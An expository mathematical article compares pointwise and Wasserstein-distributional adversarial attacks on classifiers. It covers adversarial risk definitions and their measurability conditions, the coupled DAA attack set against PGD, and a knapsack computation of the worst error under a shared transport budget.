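# Pointwise and Distributional Adversarial Attacks: How the Worst Case for Each Example Differs from the Worst Case over Distributions

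## What an adversarial attack is and where the worst case can be taken

An adversarial attack is a deliberate, usually small change to the inputs of a trained predictor that raises its error. The best-known cases come from image recognition. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, note that changing a single pixel can make a deep neural network misclassify an image, and that a sticker on a traffic sign can mislead a system that reads signs. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, point out that bad weather also lowers the accuracy of sign recognition. A worst-case analysis covers such unintended changes as well as deliberate ones.

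Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, trace the diagnosis of this weakness in neural networks to Biggio and colleagues in 2013 and Goodfellow and colleagues in 2015. The mathematics of planning for the worst case is older. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand, and to A. L. Soyster's 1973 proposal to choose the decision that does best under the worst parameter value in a set. The other source is minimax statistics, which ranks estimation methods by their worst performance over a class of possible data distributions.

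### Predictors, risk and the attacker's budget

A predictor $f$ takes an input $x$, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a guess at a label $y$, such as the object in the image. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on the error. For classification the usual theoretical choice is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one; for regression, where $y$ is a quantity, it is often the squared difference. Inputs and labels come in pairs from a data distribution $P$. The clean risk of $f$ is its expected loss on pairs that nobody has tampered with:

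$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Under the 0-1 loss the clean risk is the share of inputs that $f$ misclassifies, and clean accuracy is one minus that share.

In the setting that Peng and Yang and most of the theoretical literature study, the attacker can change the inputs to the trained model but cannot influence its training. Corrupting the training data ("poisoning") is a separate problem because it happens at a different time. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, observe that training data is contaminated before the learner makes any decision, so the learner can try to undo the contamination. A test-time attack comes after the learner has chosen a model, so the learner can only prepare for it.

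For each input $x$, the perturbation set $A(x)$ contains every input that the attacker may put in its place. The most common choice is a ball around $x$,

$$A(x) = \{x' : d(x,x') \le \varepsilon\},$$

where $d$ is a distance, for instance the ordinary Euclidean distance or the largest change to any single pixel. The number $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's budget, here a limit on each example separately. (Work on nonparametric regression, which estimates a curve without assuming a formula for it, writes $r$ for the budget.) The label stays as it was, since faint noise on a picture of a cat does not turn the cat into something else. The adversarial risk is the expected loss after the attacker has done the worst to every input:

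$$R_\varepsilon(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{x'\in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

The supremum, written sup, is the largest value of the loss over the set, or the least upper bound if there is no largest value. It is inside the expectation, so the attacker finds the worst replacement for each example separately, and the expectation then averages the resulting losses. If $A(x)$ always contains $x$, adversarial risk is at least as high as clean risk, because the attacker can leave any example unchanged. Under the 0-1 loss, robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial risk.

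For example, a classifier on the number line might output "positive" for $x > 0$ and "negative" otherwise. Half of all inputs are at 1, half are at 3, and all are labeled "positive", so the clean risk is zero. An attacker with a budget of 2 per example can move the inputs at 1 to 0, where the classifier gets them wrong, but can move the inputs at 3 only as far as 1, where the output is still correct. Adversarial risk and robust accuracy are therefore both one half.

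No training method can always reduce adversarial risk to zero, even when a classifier with zero clean risk exists. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, note that for two classes, zero adversarial risk requires the classes to be at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. On the real line, if a positive and a negative input are closer than that, an attacker can move both to their midpoint, where any classifier must give them the same label and so get one wrong.

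Definitions of adversarial risk also differ in what the attacker knows. The formula above lets the attacker see the true label $y$ before choosing $x'$. In regression, the observed outcome is $Y = f(X) + \xi$, where $f$ now stands for the true curve and $\xi$ for random noise. In the 2025 paper, Peng and Yang compare the prediction at the perturbed input with $f(X)$ instead of $Y$, so their attacker doesn't see the future outcome. The choice matters little for convergence results because, with absolute error as the loss, letting the attacker see $Y$ raises the adversarial risk by at most $\mathbb{E}|\xi|$, the average size of the noise.

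For a neural network, the exact supremum usually can't be computed. Attack algorithms approximate it by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and projecting the result back into $A(x)$ whenever it leaves the set. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Bai and colleagues note, because a better attack might find more errors. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation changes the answer for particular inputs.

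### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

An attacker who changes a whole distribution needs a budget of another kind, a limit on the distance between the original distribution $P$ and the altered one $Q$. The Wasserstein distance is the standard choice. Kuhn and colleagues picture the two distributions as piles of sand. A transport plan, or coupling, lists how much sand travels from each origin to each destination so that the first pile takes the shape of the second. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan $\pi$, with distances averaged in the $p$-th power:

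$$W_p(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The infimum, written inf, is the counterpart of the supremum and gives the smallest value. For $p = \infty$, the longest distance that any sand travels replaces the average, and $W_\infty$ is that distance under the plan that makes it as short as possible.

Suppose the attacker in the example above wants to move every input to 0. Half of the mass travels a distance of 1 and half travels a distance of 3, and with a single destination there is only one possible plan. The three distances are then

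- $W_1 = \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac12\cdot 3 = 2$,
- $W_2 = \sqrt{\tfrac12\cdot 1^2 + \tfrac12\cdot 3^2} = \sqrt5 \approx 2.24$,
- $W_\infty = 3$.

A higher order $p$ gives long moves more weight, so the distances $W_p$ differ more when a little mass moves far. For example, if one hundredth of the mass moves a distance of 10 and the rest stays put, $W_1$ is 0.1, $W_2$ is 1 and $W_\infty$ is 10. $W_\infty$ depends only on the longest move, however little mass moves that far. Kuhn and colleagues prove that $W_p$ never decreases as $p$ rises, so for a fixed budget $\varepsilon$, the set of distributions within distance $\varepsilon$ of $P$ is largest at $p = 1$ and smallest at $p = \infty$.

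Labels need special treatment, because an attack could otherwise turn a "positive" example into a "negative" one without using any of its transport budget. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) and Bai and colleagues both set the distance between two examples with different labels to infinity, so an attack with a finite budget cannot change the labels.

The same distance has a second use that is easy to confuse with this one. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) treats the brightness of a single image as the mass to be moved and limits how far it may move between pixels. With a limit equivalent to shifting 10% of an image's mass by one pixel, the attack cut a standard classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, from 94.7% to 3%. Each image still has its own limit, so this is a per-example attack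 with an unusual choice of $d$.

### Three places for the worst case

The adversarial risk defined earlier takes the worst case inside the expectation. In this kind of attack, called pointwise, the attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each test example separately, with the same size limit for every example.

In a distributional attack the supremum moves outside the expectation. The attacker picks an entire distribution $Q$ from a set around $P$, and the predictor suffers its expected loss under $Q$:

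$$\sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

*Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), on neural networks that manage financial risk, compares the pointwise and distributional definitions in these terms. In the number-line example, applying the attacker's budget of 2 to $W_1$ instead of to each input raises the error from one half to 1. The attacker can now move every input to 0, because the inputs at 1 move a distance of 1 and the inputs at 3 move a distance of 3, for an average of exactly 2.

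If $W_2$ is limited to 2, the mean squared distance can be at most 4. Moving all the inputs at 1 uses 0.5 of this. Moving inputs at 3 uses 9 per unit of mass, so the remaining 3.5 is enough to move about 0.39 of the total mass. The error is then 8/9. The attacker moves some of the inputs at 3 and leaves others in place, although they are identical. A pointwise attacker never has reason to do this. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) builds attacks on this principle. Its algorithm collects several candidate perturbations for each data point, then divides the point's probability mass among them to maximize the expected loss within a single Wasserstein limit for the whole data set.

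The worst case can also range over the unknown distribution $P$ itself. So far $P$ was fixed, and the only question was what an attacker could do to it. A learner does not know $P$. The learner has a sample of $n$ examples and perhaps some general knowledge, for instance that the true curve is smooth to a certain degree, and this knowledge defines a class $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions that might have produced the data. An estimator $\hat f$ is a procedure that turns a sample into a predictor. Its worst case over the class is

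$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}\sim P}\big[R_P(\hat f)\big],$$

where $R_P$ is the risk when the data come from $P$. The minimax estimator makes this quantity as small as possible, exactly or up to a constant factor.

This worst case can be bad even if nobody perturbs anything. Suppose a learner sees a few inputs at 1 and 3, all labeled "positive", and has to decide where "negative" begins. If the distribution has a little mass between 0 and 1, a small sample may include no points from that region, and the labels there could be positive or negative. More data shrinks the problem because the training and test examples both come from $P$. Under a distributional attack, the training data come from $P$ but the test data come from $Q$, and no amount of data from $P$ removes the attacker's budget.

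The two difficulties can occur together. Peng and Yang study, in the 2025 paper, the quantity

$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{X'\in A(X)}\big|\hat f(X')-f(X)\big|^q\Big],\qquad 1\le q<\infty,$$

which has a pointwise attacker on the inside and an unknown distribution on the outside. The expectation covers both the sample and the new input $X$.

Researchers use "distributional" both for an attacker's choice of $Q$ and for a learner's ignorance of $P$. Much of the overlap comes from distributionally robust optimisation, the search for the decision that performs best under the worst distribution in a given set. Kuhn and colleagues call this set an ambiguity set and describe it as the distributions consistent with the available information, which corresponds to ignorance of $P$. Blanchet and colleagues apply one formula, the worst expected loss over a neighbourhood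 of the sample, both when the sample is too small to determine its source and when the test data differ from the source, possibly because malicious actors have altered them. The neighbourhood contains candidates for the true distribution in the first case and distributions an opponent could choose in the second. Below, "distributional attack" means that an opponent chooses $Q$, and "worst case over a class" means that a learner does not know $P$.

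Whether pointwise and distributional attacks do equal damage depends mainly on whether the set of allowed attacks lets the attacker treat each example independently of the others. If it does, making the worst move on every example produces the worst distribution, and the two risks are equal. A limit on $W_\infty$ has this property because it caps the distance each piece of mass may travel without limiting the total distance. In the number-line example, a limit of 2 on $W_\infty$ keeps the inputs at 3 out of reach and gives an error of one half, the same as the pointwise attack. Pydi and Jog prove that the two risks are equal in general, under mild conditions on the loss.

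Examples can depend on each other through a shared budget or a shared perturbation. Replacing the cap on each example with a cap on the average, as with $W_1$ and $W_2$ above, strengthens the attacker, who can then move one input less and another farther. Requiring the same perturbation for all examples weakens the attacker. Suppose positive inputs are at 1 and negative inputs at −1, in equal numbers, and the attacker can shift inputs by up to 2. An attacker who chooses a shift for each input can make the classifier wrong every time. An attacker who must apply one shift to all inputs can cause errors on only half of them, since a shift to the left leaves the negative inputs on the correct side and a shift to the right does the same for the positive ones. The worst case over a class depends on how much the learner knows about $P$ and how much data the learner has, not on whether examples are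 independent.

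## When attacking each example separately is the worst attack on the distribution

When the attacker's limit applies to each example separately, no attack on the whole distribution does more damage than the pointwise attack. For a predictor $f$, a loss $\ell$ and a budget $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]\;=\;\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

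The left side is the adversarial risk, and the right side is the worst-case risk under a distributional attack with a limit on $W_\infty$. As before, neither attacker can change the labels.

The link between the two problems goes back at least to a 2017 workshop paper by Staib and Jegelka, *Distributionally robust deep learning as a generalization of adversarial training*. Pydi and Jog list it among the works that treat the lowest achievable adversarial risk as the value of a distributionally robust optimisation problem. *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation* (Khim and Loh, 2019) proves that the two problems have equal values for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values. Pydi and Jog later worked out which conditions this equality needs.

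### Proof of the equality

Let $\bar\ell(x,y)$ be the supremum inside the expectation on the left, which is the worst loss within reach of the example $(x,y)$. The proof shows that each side is at least as large as the other.

Start with a map $m$ that sends each example $(x,y)$ to an allowed input $m(x,y)$ where the loss is as high as possible. Applying $m$ to all the mass of $P$, and leaving the labels alone, produces a new distribution $Q^*$. The map is also a transport plan from $P$ to $Q^*$, and under this plan nothing moves further than $\varepsilon$. So $W_\infty(Q^*,P)\le\varepsilon$, and $Q^*$ is one of the distributions that the attacker on the right may choose. Its expected loss is

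$$\mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f(m(x,y)),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\bar\ell(x,y)\big],$$

so the right side is at least as large as the left. If the loss approaches its supremum without reaching it, a map that comes within $\delta$ of the supremum everywhere gives the same result up to $\delta$, and $\delta$ can be as small as one likes.

For the other direction, take any $Q$ with $W_\infty(Q,P)\le\varepsilon$. There is then a coupling $\pi$ of $P$ and $Q$ in which no mass moves further than $\varepsilon$. This needs a short argument, because $W_\infty$ is an infimum over couplings and an infimum need not be a minimum. Khim and Loh take a sequence of couplings whose longest moves are at most $\varepsilon+1/k$ for $k=1,2,\dots$ and pass to a limit. The limit exists because every coupling in the sequence has the same two distributions at its ends, so no mass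 can drift off to infinity. Under $\pi$, each $x'$ is an allowed replacement for the $x$ it came from, so its loss is at most $\bar\ell(x,y)$. Averaging over $\pi$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\bar\ell(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_P\big[\bar\ell(x,y)\big].$$

This holds for every allowed $Q$, so the right side can't exceed the left.

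In the earlier number-line example ("positive" for $x>0$, inputs at 1 and 3, a budget of 2), the map $m$ can send 1 to 0 and leave 3 where it is. A more elaborate $Q$ could scatter the inputs at 1 over several destinations between −1 and 3, and those at 3 between 1 and 5. The classifier would still be right on every input that started at 3, and it would now also be right on any input from 1 that landed above 0. Scattering doesn't help the attacker because the average loss over several destinations is never higher than the loss at the worst of them.

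The proof also works if each input has its own perturbation set $A(x)$, provided that $Q$ ranges over every distribution the attacker can reach by moving each $x$ within $A(x)$. It fails when how one example may move depends on how the others move. Under a limit on $W_1$ or $W_2$, the first half of the proof still holds, so the distributional worst case is at least as large as the pointwise one, as Khim and Loh also show. The second half fails because some mass may move further than $\varepsilon$. If all examples must share one perturbation, the second half holds but the first fails, because the map $m$ may need different perturbations for different examples.

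### Measurability of the worst loss and the worst map

The proof assumes that $\bar\ell$ has an expectation and that $Q^*$ is a probability distribution. Both assumptions can fail for technical reasons. Probability theory ordinarily assigns probabilities to Borel sets, the sets one can build from open sets by countably many unions, intersections and complements. The supremum in $\bar\ell$ runs over uncountably many inputs $x'$, so the set where $\bar\ell$ exceeds a given value may not be Borel.

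Pydi and Jog construct an example for two-class classification. Let $A$ be the region where the classifier answers 1. An attacker can cause an error on an input with label 0 exactly when the input is within $\varepsilon$ of some point of $A$. These inputs form the set $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, the union of all closed balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around points of $A$. The construction starts with a Borel set $S$ in a square of side $2\varepsilon$ whose projection onto one side of the square is not a Borel set (such sets exist). The square is then bent into a half-cylinder of radius $\varepsilon$ in three-dimensional space, and the bent copy of $S$ is the region $A$. A point on the axis of the cylinder is exactly $\varepsilon$ away from the surface points in its own cross-section and further from all the others, so it belongs to $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ exactly when its position along the axis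 is in the projection of $S$. So $A$ is a Borel set but $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ isn't, and the adversarial risk of this classifier is undefined if only Borel sets are assigned probabilities.

Slightly enlarging the family of sets solves this problem. $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$ is always an analytic set, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set. Every probability distribution assigns a probability to such sets once we complete it, which means giving probability zero to every subset of a zero-probability set. For general losses, Pydi and Jog require the loss to be upper semi-analytic, which means that for every number $t$, the inputs with a loss above $t$ form an analytic set. Every Borel measurable loss meets this condition, so it excludes no loss that a practitioner is likely to use.

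The map $m$ must also be measurable. If a worst $x'$ is chosen arbitrarily for each $x$, $m$ may be so irregular that $Q^*$ has no well-defined probabilities. Khim and Loh do not address this in their proof. They infer from the compactness of the ball that a random variable attaining the maximum exists, but compactness only guarantees a maximizer for each input, and a measurable way to choose among maximizers is still needed. Pydi and Jog use a measurable selection theorem to obtain, for every $\delta>0$, a measurable map that comes within $\delta$ of the worst loss everywhere. For the 0-1 loss they set $\delta=\tfrac12$. Two numbers that are each 0 or 1 and differ by less than one half are equal, so the nearly optimal map is exactly optimal.

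For other losses, a worst distribution may not exist even though the equality holds. Suppose the loss at input $x$ is $x$ for $0\le x<1$ and 0 everywhere else, and all the mass of $P$ is at 0. With a budget of 1, the attacker can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so both sides of the equality are 1 and no $Q$ attains that value. Upper semi-continuity rules this out because the loss must then take the higher value at any jump.

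None of this affects an attack on a finite test set, because the map needs values at only finitely many points and any choice of values is measurable. Pydi and Jog accept that ignoring measurability may be harmless in applied research, but report that it has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical work.

### Five definitions of adversarial risk and when they agree

The literature contains several definitions of adversarial risk that look interchangeable. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* compares five of them:

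- **Expected supremum, or set expansion.** This is the left side of the equality. For two classes with frequencies $w_0$ and $w_1$ and input distributions $p_0$ and $p_1$, it becomes $w_0\,p_0(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})+w_1\,p_1((A^c)^{\oplus\varepsilon})$ under the 0-1 loss, where $A^c$ is the region in which the classifier answers 0.
- **Closed expansion.** The set of all points whose distance from $A$ is at most $\varepsilon$ replaces $A^{\oplus\varepsilon}$, and likewise for $A^c$. The new sets are closed, so they are always measurable.
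- **Transport maps.** The attacker chooses a measurable map for each label that moves no input further than $\varepsilon$.
- **Markov kernels.** The attacker may randomize, drawing $x'$ from a distribution that depends on $x$ and $y$, again within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.
- **$W_\infty$ balls.** For each label, the attacker replaces the distribution of inputs with another one within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$.

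Three of these stand in a fixed order:

$$R_{\text{map}}\le R_{\text{kernel}}\le R_{W_\infty}.$$

A map is a deterministic kernel, and any kernel with budget $\varepsilon$ produces a distribution inside the $W_\infty$ ball. Earlier work had not established when equality holds. Pydi and Jog give the following conditions.

| Definitions that agree | Two classes, 0-1 loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|
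| Expected supremum and $W_\infty$ ball | Borel region $A$, or Lebesgue measurable $A$ in Euclidean space | Upper semi-analytic loss, or Lebesgue measurable loss in Euclidean space |
| These and transport maps | Borel region $A$ | Upper semi-continuous loss (Markov kernels agree as well) |
| These and closed expansion | Lebesgue measurable $A$ in Euclidean space, and $p_0$, $p_1$ have densities | Not applicable |

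The condition in the middle of the last column may be stricter than necessary. For any upper semi-analytic loss, the nearly optimal maps from the selection theorem already bring $R_{\text{map}}$ within $\delta$ of the expected supremum, which should be enough to make the values equal. Upper semi-continuity would then matter for whether a single map attains that value.

Closed expansion is the definition most likely to give a different number. Suppose a classifier labels $x$ "negative" only when $x<0$, all inputs are "positive" and sit at 2, and the budget is 2. The attacker can move the inputs only as far as 0, which is still labeled "positive", so the adversarial risk is zero. But the distance from 2 to the region $x<0$ is exactly 2, so under closed expansion every input counts as an error and the risk is 1. In Euclidean space, the set of points at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ from $A$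 has zero volume, so the difference disappears if the inputs have a density.

In Euclidean space, Pydi and Jog also have a second proof that never selects a map. For an input distribution $\mu$, let $v(A)=\mu(A^{\oplus\varepsilon})$, which is the most probability an attacker could bring into region $A$. This function satisfies

$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B),$$

which makes it what Huber and Strassen called a 2-alternating capacity. A lemma from their 1973 work on robust hypothesis tests then supplies, for any given $A$, a distribution $\nu$ with $\nu(A)=v(A)$ and $\nu(B)\le v(B)$ for every other region $B$. The second property implies that $W_\infty(\mu,\nu)\le\varepsilon$, so $\nu$ is a worst distribution for the classifier's errors on that class. The lemma establishes that $\nu$ exists but not how to move each input to get there. For this reason the result for Lebesgue measurable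 regions in the first row of the table doesn't extend to transport maps.

### Continuous losses and regression

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk Under Misspecified Models*, avoid most of the measure theory by assuming continuity. Inputs lie in the unit cube, before and after the attack, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. If the loss and the predictor are both continuous, the loss reaches its maximum over each perturbation set, and a measurable map sends each example to a maximizer. The adversarial risk under $P$ is then the ordinary risk under a shifted distribution $P^*$, and no other distribution the attacker may choose gives a higher risk. The theorem covers a network that outputs a continuous score, with a continuous loss on that score, but not a classifier with a hard yes-or-no output, which jumps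 at the decision boundary.

Their version also handles regression, where the outcome $y$ is a number. Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two examples by adding the difference in outcomes to the difference in inputs. A plain $W_\infty$ ball under this distance would let the attacker change the outcomes too, and the equality would fail. For instance, if a predictor always outputs 0 and the outcome is always ½, the squared loss is ¼ whatever the inputs are, but an attacker who could also raise the outcome by $\varepsilon$ would increase the loss to $(\tfrac12+\varepsilon)^2$. The theorem therefore keeps the distribution of outcomes fixed and requires that, for each value of $y$, the distribution of inputs with that outcome stay within $W_\infty$ distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Peng and Yang's regression attacker follows the same pattern, with the true curve's value at the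 original input in place of $y$.

Continuity also yields a simple bound on the damage. Let $L_f$ be the predictor's Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it, and let $L_\ell$ be the corresponding constant for the loss as a function of the prediction. Liu and colleagues show that

$$R(f)\le R_\varepsilon(f)\le R(f)+L_\ell L_f\,\varepsilon.$$

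If the loss is absolute error ($L_\ell=1$), the predictor has $L_f=2$, and the budget is 0.1, an attack can add at most 0.2 to the risk. Because the pointwise and distributional worst cases are equal, the same bound holds for every distribution in the allowed set.

### A coupled attack under separate limits

In 2018 the strongest general-purpose attack on neural networks was projected gradient descent (PGD), described earlier. In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) argued that PGD's results "are not globally optimal" because PGD perturbs each image independently, while what matters is the risk over the whole distribution. Their alternative, DAA, makes the perturbations depend on each other.

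DAA treats a batch of 100 to 200 test images as a sample from the adversarial distribution and moves them together. In the variant called DAA-BLOB, each step updates image $i$ by

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi_i\Big\{x_i+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla L(x_i)+\frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big[K(x_i,x_j)\nabla L(x_j)+\nabla_{x_j}K(x_i,x_j)\big]\Big)\Big\}.$$

Here $L$ is the network's loss at an image with its true label, $\eta$ is the step size, $M$ is the number of images in the batch, and $K$ is a kernel, a similarity score that falls towards zero as two images move apart. The first term in the sum adds the gradients of similar images, and the second pushes images apart. The constant $c$ sets the coupling strength. With $c=0$ or $M=1$, the method reduces to PGD. The operation $\Pi_i$ clips each pixel to within the budget of its original value and to the valid brightness range.

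Zheng and colleagues tested DAA mainly on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. The MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 networks came from MadryLab, an MIT group that ranked attacks on a public leaderboard. The table gives accuracy after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Perturbation limits are on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

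| Data set and limit per pixel | Runs | PGD | DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1 | about 92.5% | about 90.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 random starts | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.2 | 1 | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 random starts | 68.54% | 65.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 | 14.59% | 14.43% |

DAA took first place on the leaderboards for both MadryLab models. The abstract published with the conference version (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2019) gives a slightly lower MNIST figure, 88.56%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DAA cut accuracy to 16.43%, compared with about 70% under the baseline attack. But the baseline was a randomized single-step attack, not PGD, so we can learn little about coupling from this comparison.

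The gains over PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are too large to be chance; paired significance tests gave p-values close to zero. But they can't come from coupling as such. The operation $\Pi_i$ gives every image its own limit, and what happens to one image never changes what the attacker may do to another. For a test set of $N$ images with perturbation sets $A(x_i)$,

$$\max_{x_1'\in A(x_1),\,\dots,\,x_N'\in A(x_N)}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N L(x_i')=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ \max_{x_i'\in A(x_i)}L(x_i').$$

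The $W_\infty$ equality extends this from the test set to the population. An exact pointwise attack would do at least as much damage as any coupled one, so DAA can beat PGD only where PGD fails to find the worst perturbation. Zheng and colleagues show ten digits that DAA caused the model to misclassify after PGD had failed with 50 random starts. Each of those perturbations is also a valid pointwise attack.

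The effect of restarts fits this explanation. On MNIST, going from one run to 50 lowered accuracy under PGD by about 3 points, more than DAA gained over PGD in either row. The gap between the two attacks shrank from about 2 points to 0.7. (The single-run figures may refer to MadryLab's public model and the others to its secret one, but DAA's 50-start results on the two models differ by only about 0.1 points.) On Fashion-MNIST the gap shrank from 3.9 points to 2.8. On CIFAR-10 there was almost no gap even with one run. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that the CIFAR-10 data are too complex and sparse for the test images to represent the distribution well. Alternatively, PGD may already have been close to the worst case that either method could find.

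Both attacks raised the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. The table reports accuracy instead, and a wrong answer can have a lower loss than a right one. If a network gives three labels probabilities of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 and the first is correct, the answer is right and the loss is 1.08. If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.55 and 0, the answer is wrong and the loss is only 0.80. So even a perfect maximizer of cross-entropy could miss some errors, and DAA's extra terms might happen to find them. This probably explains little of the gain, because a second loss that compares the correct label's score with the highest score among the wrong labels gave nearly the same gap on MNIST, 89.57% against 88.85%. A pointwise attack that maximized the 0-1 loss directly would also find the errors that cross-entropy misses.

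The argument for coupling does have force in the optimisation problem that Zheng and colleagues formulated before they designed DAA. That problem limits the $W_2$ distance between the original and the adversarial distribution, so the attacker can perturb one image less and another more. DAA removes this option by clipping each image to its own range. *Flow-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) similarly claims that attacks with a $W_2$ limit disrupt a fixed classifier more effectively than pointwise attacks do.

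## Attacks that share one budget across all examples

A limit on $W_p$ with finite $p$ gives the attacker one budget for the whole distribution. An attack stays within the limit if some transport plan $\pi$ from $P$ to the attacked distribution satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[d(x,x')^p\big]\le\varepsilon^p.$$

Any transport plan that moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$ meets this limit, so the $W_p$ ball contains the $W_\infty$ ball of the same radius. It also contains distributions in which some mass moves further than $\varepsilon$.

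Bai and colleagues call the finite-$p$ attack "strictly stronger" than the pointwise one, citing Staib and Jegelka's 2017 paper. They explain that an attacker can make small changes to images near the decision boundary and use more of the budget on images farther away. A pointwise attacker can't transfer budget between inputs. It wastes $0.9\varepsilon$ on an input that needs a move of only $0.1\varepsilon$ to become an error, and the whole $\varepsilon$ on an input that needs a move of $2\varepsilon$.

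Suppose the pointwise attack with budget $\varepsilon$ achieves a classification error rate of $e$. Its successful moves use at most $\varepsilon^p e$ in total, so an attacker with a $W_p$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can copy them and still have at least $\varepsilon^p(1-e)$ left, which the pointwise attack wastes. If $e<1$ and the attacker can turn some of the remaining inputs into errors at a finite distance, the $W_p$ attack achieves a strictly higher error rate.

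### Classification error as a knapsack problem

*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows how to calculate the worst error rate exactly. For each example $i$, let the distance to misclassification, $d_i$, be the shortest distance from $x_i$ to an input where the classifier's answer differs from the label $y_i$. An example that the classifier already gets wrong has $d_i=0$, and an input exactly on the decision boundary counts as an error.

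For a linear classifier that predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x+b$, with labels coded as $+1$ and $-1$, a correctly classified example lies at Euclidean distance $d_i=y_i(\theta^\top x_i+b)/\|\theta\|$ from the decision boundary. No such formula exists for neural networks in general. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* notes that the distances can be difficult to compute for nonlinear classifiers, although the rest of the calculation is easy once they are known.

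Let example $i$ have weight $w_i$, which is $1/N$ in an ordinary test set of $N$ examples. For any attack, let $v_i$ be the mass that starts at example $i$ and ends at an error. Each unit of this mass travels at least $d_i$ and so uses at least $d_i^p$ of the budget. The error rate is $\sum_i v_i$, and it can't exceed the value of

$$\max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i d_i^p\,v_i\le\varepsilon^p,\quad 0\le v_i\le w_i.$$

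The attacker can reach this value, or get arbitrarily close to it, by moving mass $v_i$ from each example $i$ to its nearest error and leaving the rest in place. Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the result for a general transport cost. Setting the cost to $d^p$ and the budget to $\varepsilon^p$ gives the version for $W_p$.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable goods and may cut any item into pieces. Every unit of mass adds the same amount to the error rate, so the attacker does best by taking examples in order of increasing distance until the budget runs out. Any other order wastes budget, because replacing a distant example with a nearer one keeps the error rate the same and uses less of the budget.

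Suppose four examples, each with weight ¼, lie 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0 from the decision boundary. With a budget of 0.3, the attacker can move the examples by an average distance of at most 0.3 under $W_1$, or an average squared distance of at most $0.3^2=0.09$ under $W_2$.

| Distance to the boundary | Cost of moving the whole example, $W_1$ | Cost of moving the whole example, $W_2$ |
|---|---|---|
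| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| 0.6 | 0.150 | 0.0900 |
| 2.0 | 0.500 | 1.0000 |

A pointwise attacker reaches the examples at 0.1 and 0.3, for an error rate of 50%.

Under $W_2$, moving these two examples uses a total of 0.025, which leaves 0.065 in the budget. Moving mass from the example at 0.6 uses 0.36 per unit of mass, so the attacker can move $0.065/0.36\approx0.181$ of the total mass from there. The error rate is then 68.1%.

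Under $W_1$, moving the three nearest examples uses 0.25 of the total budget of 0.30. The remaining 0.05 is enough to move a mass of $0.05/2.0=0.025$ from the example at 2.0, which brings the error rate to 77.5%.

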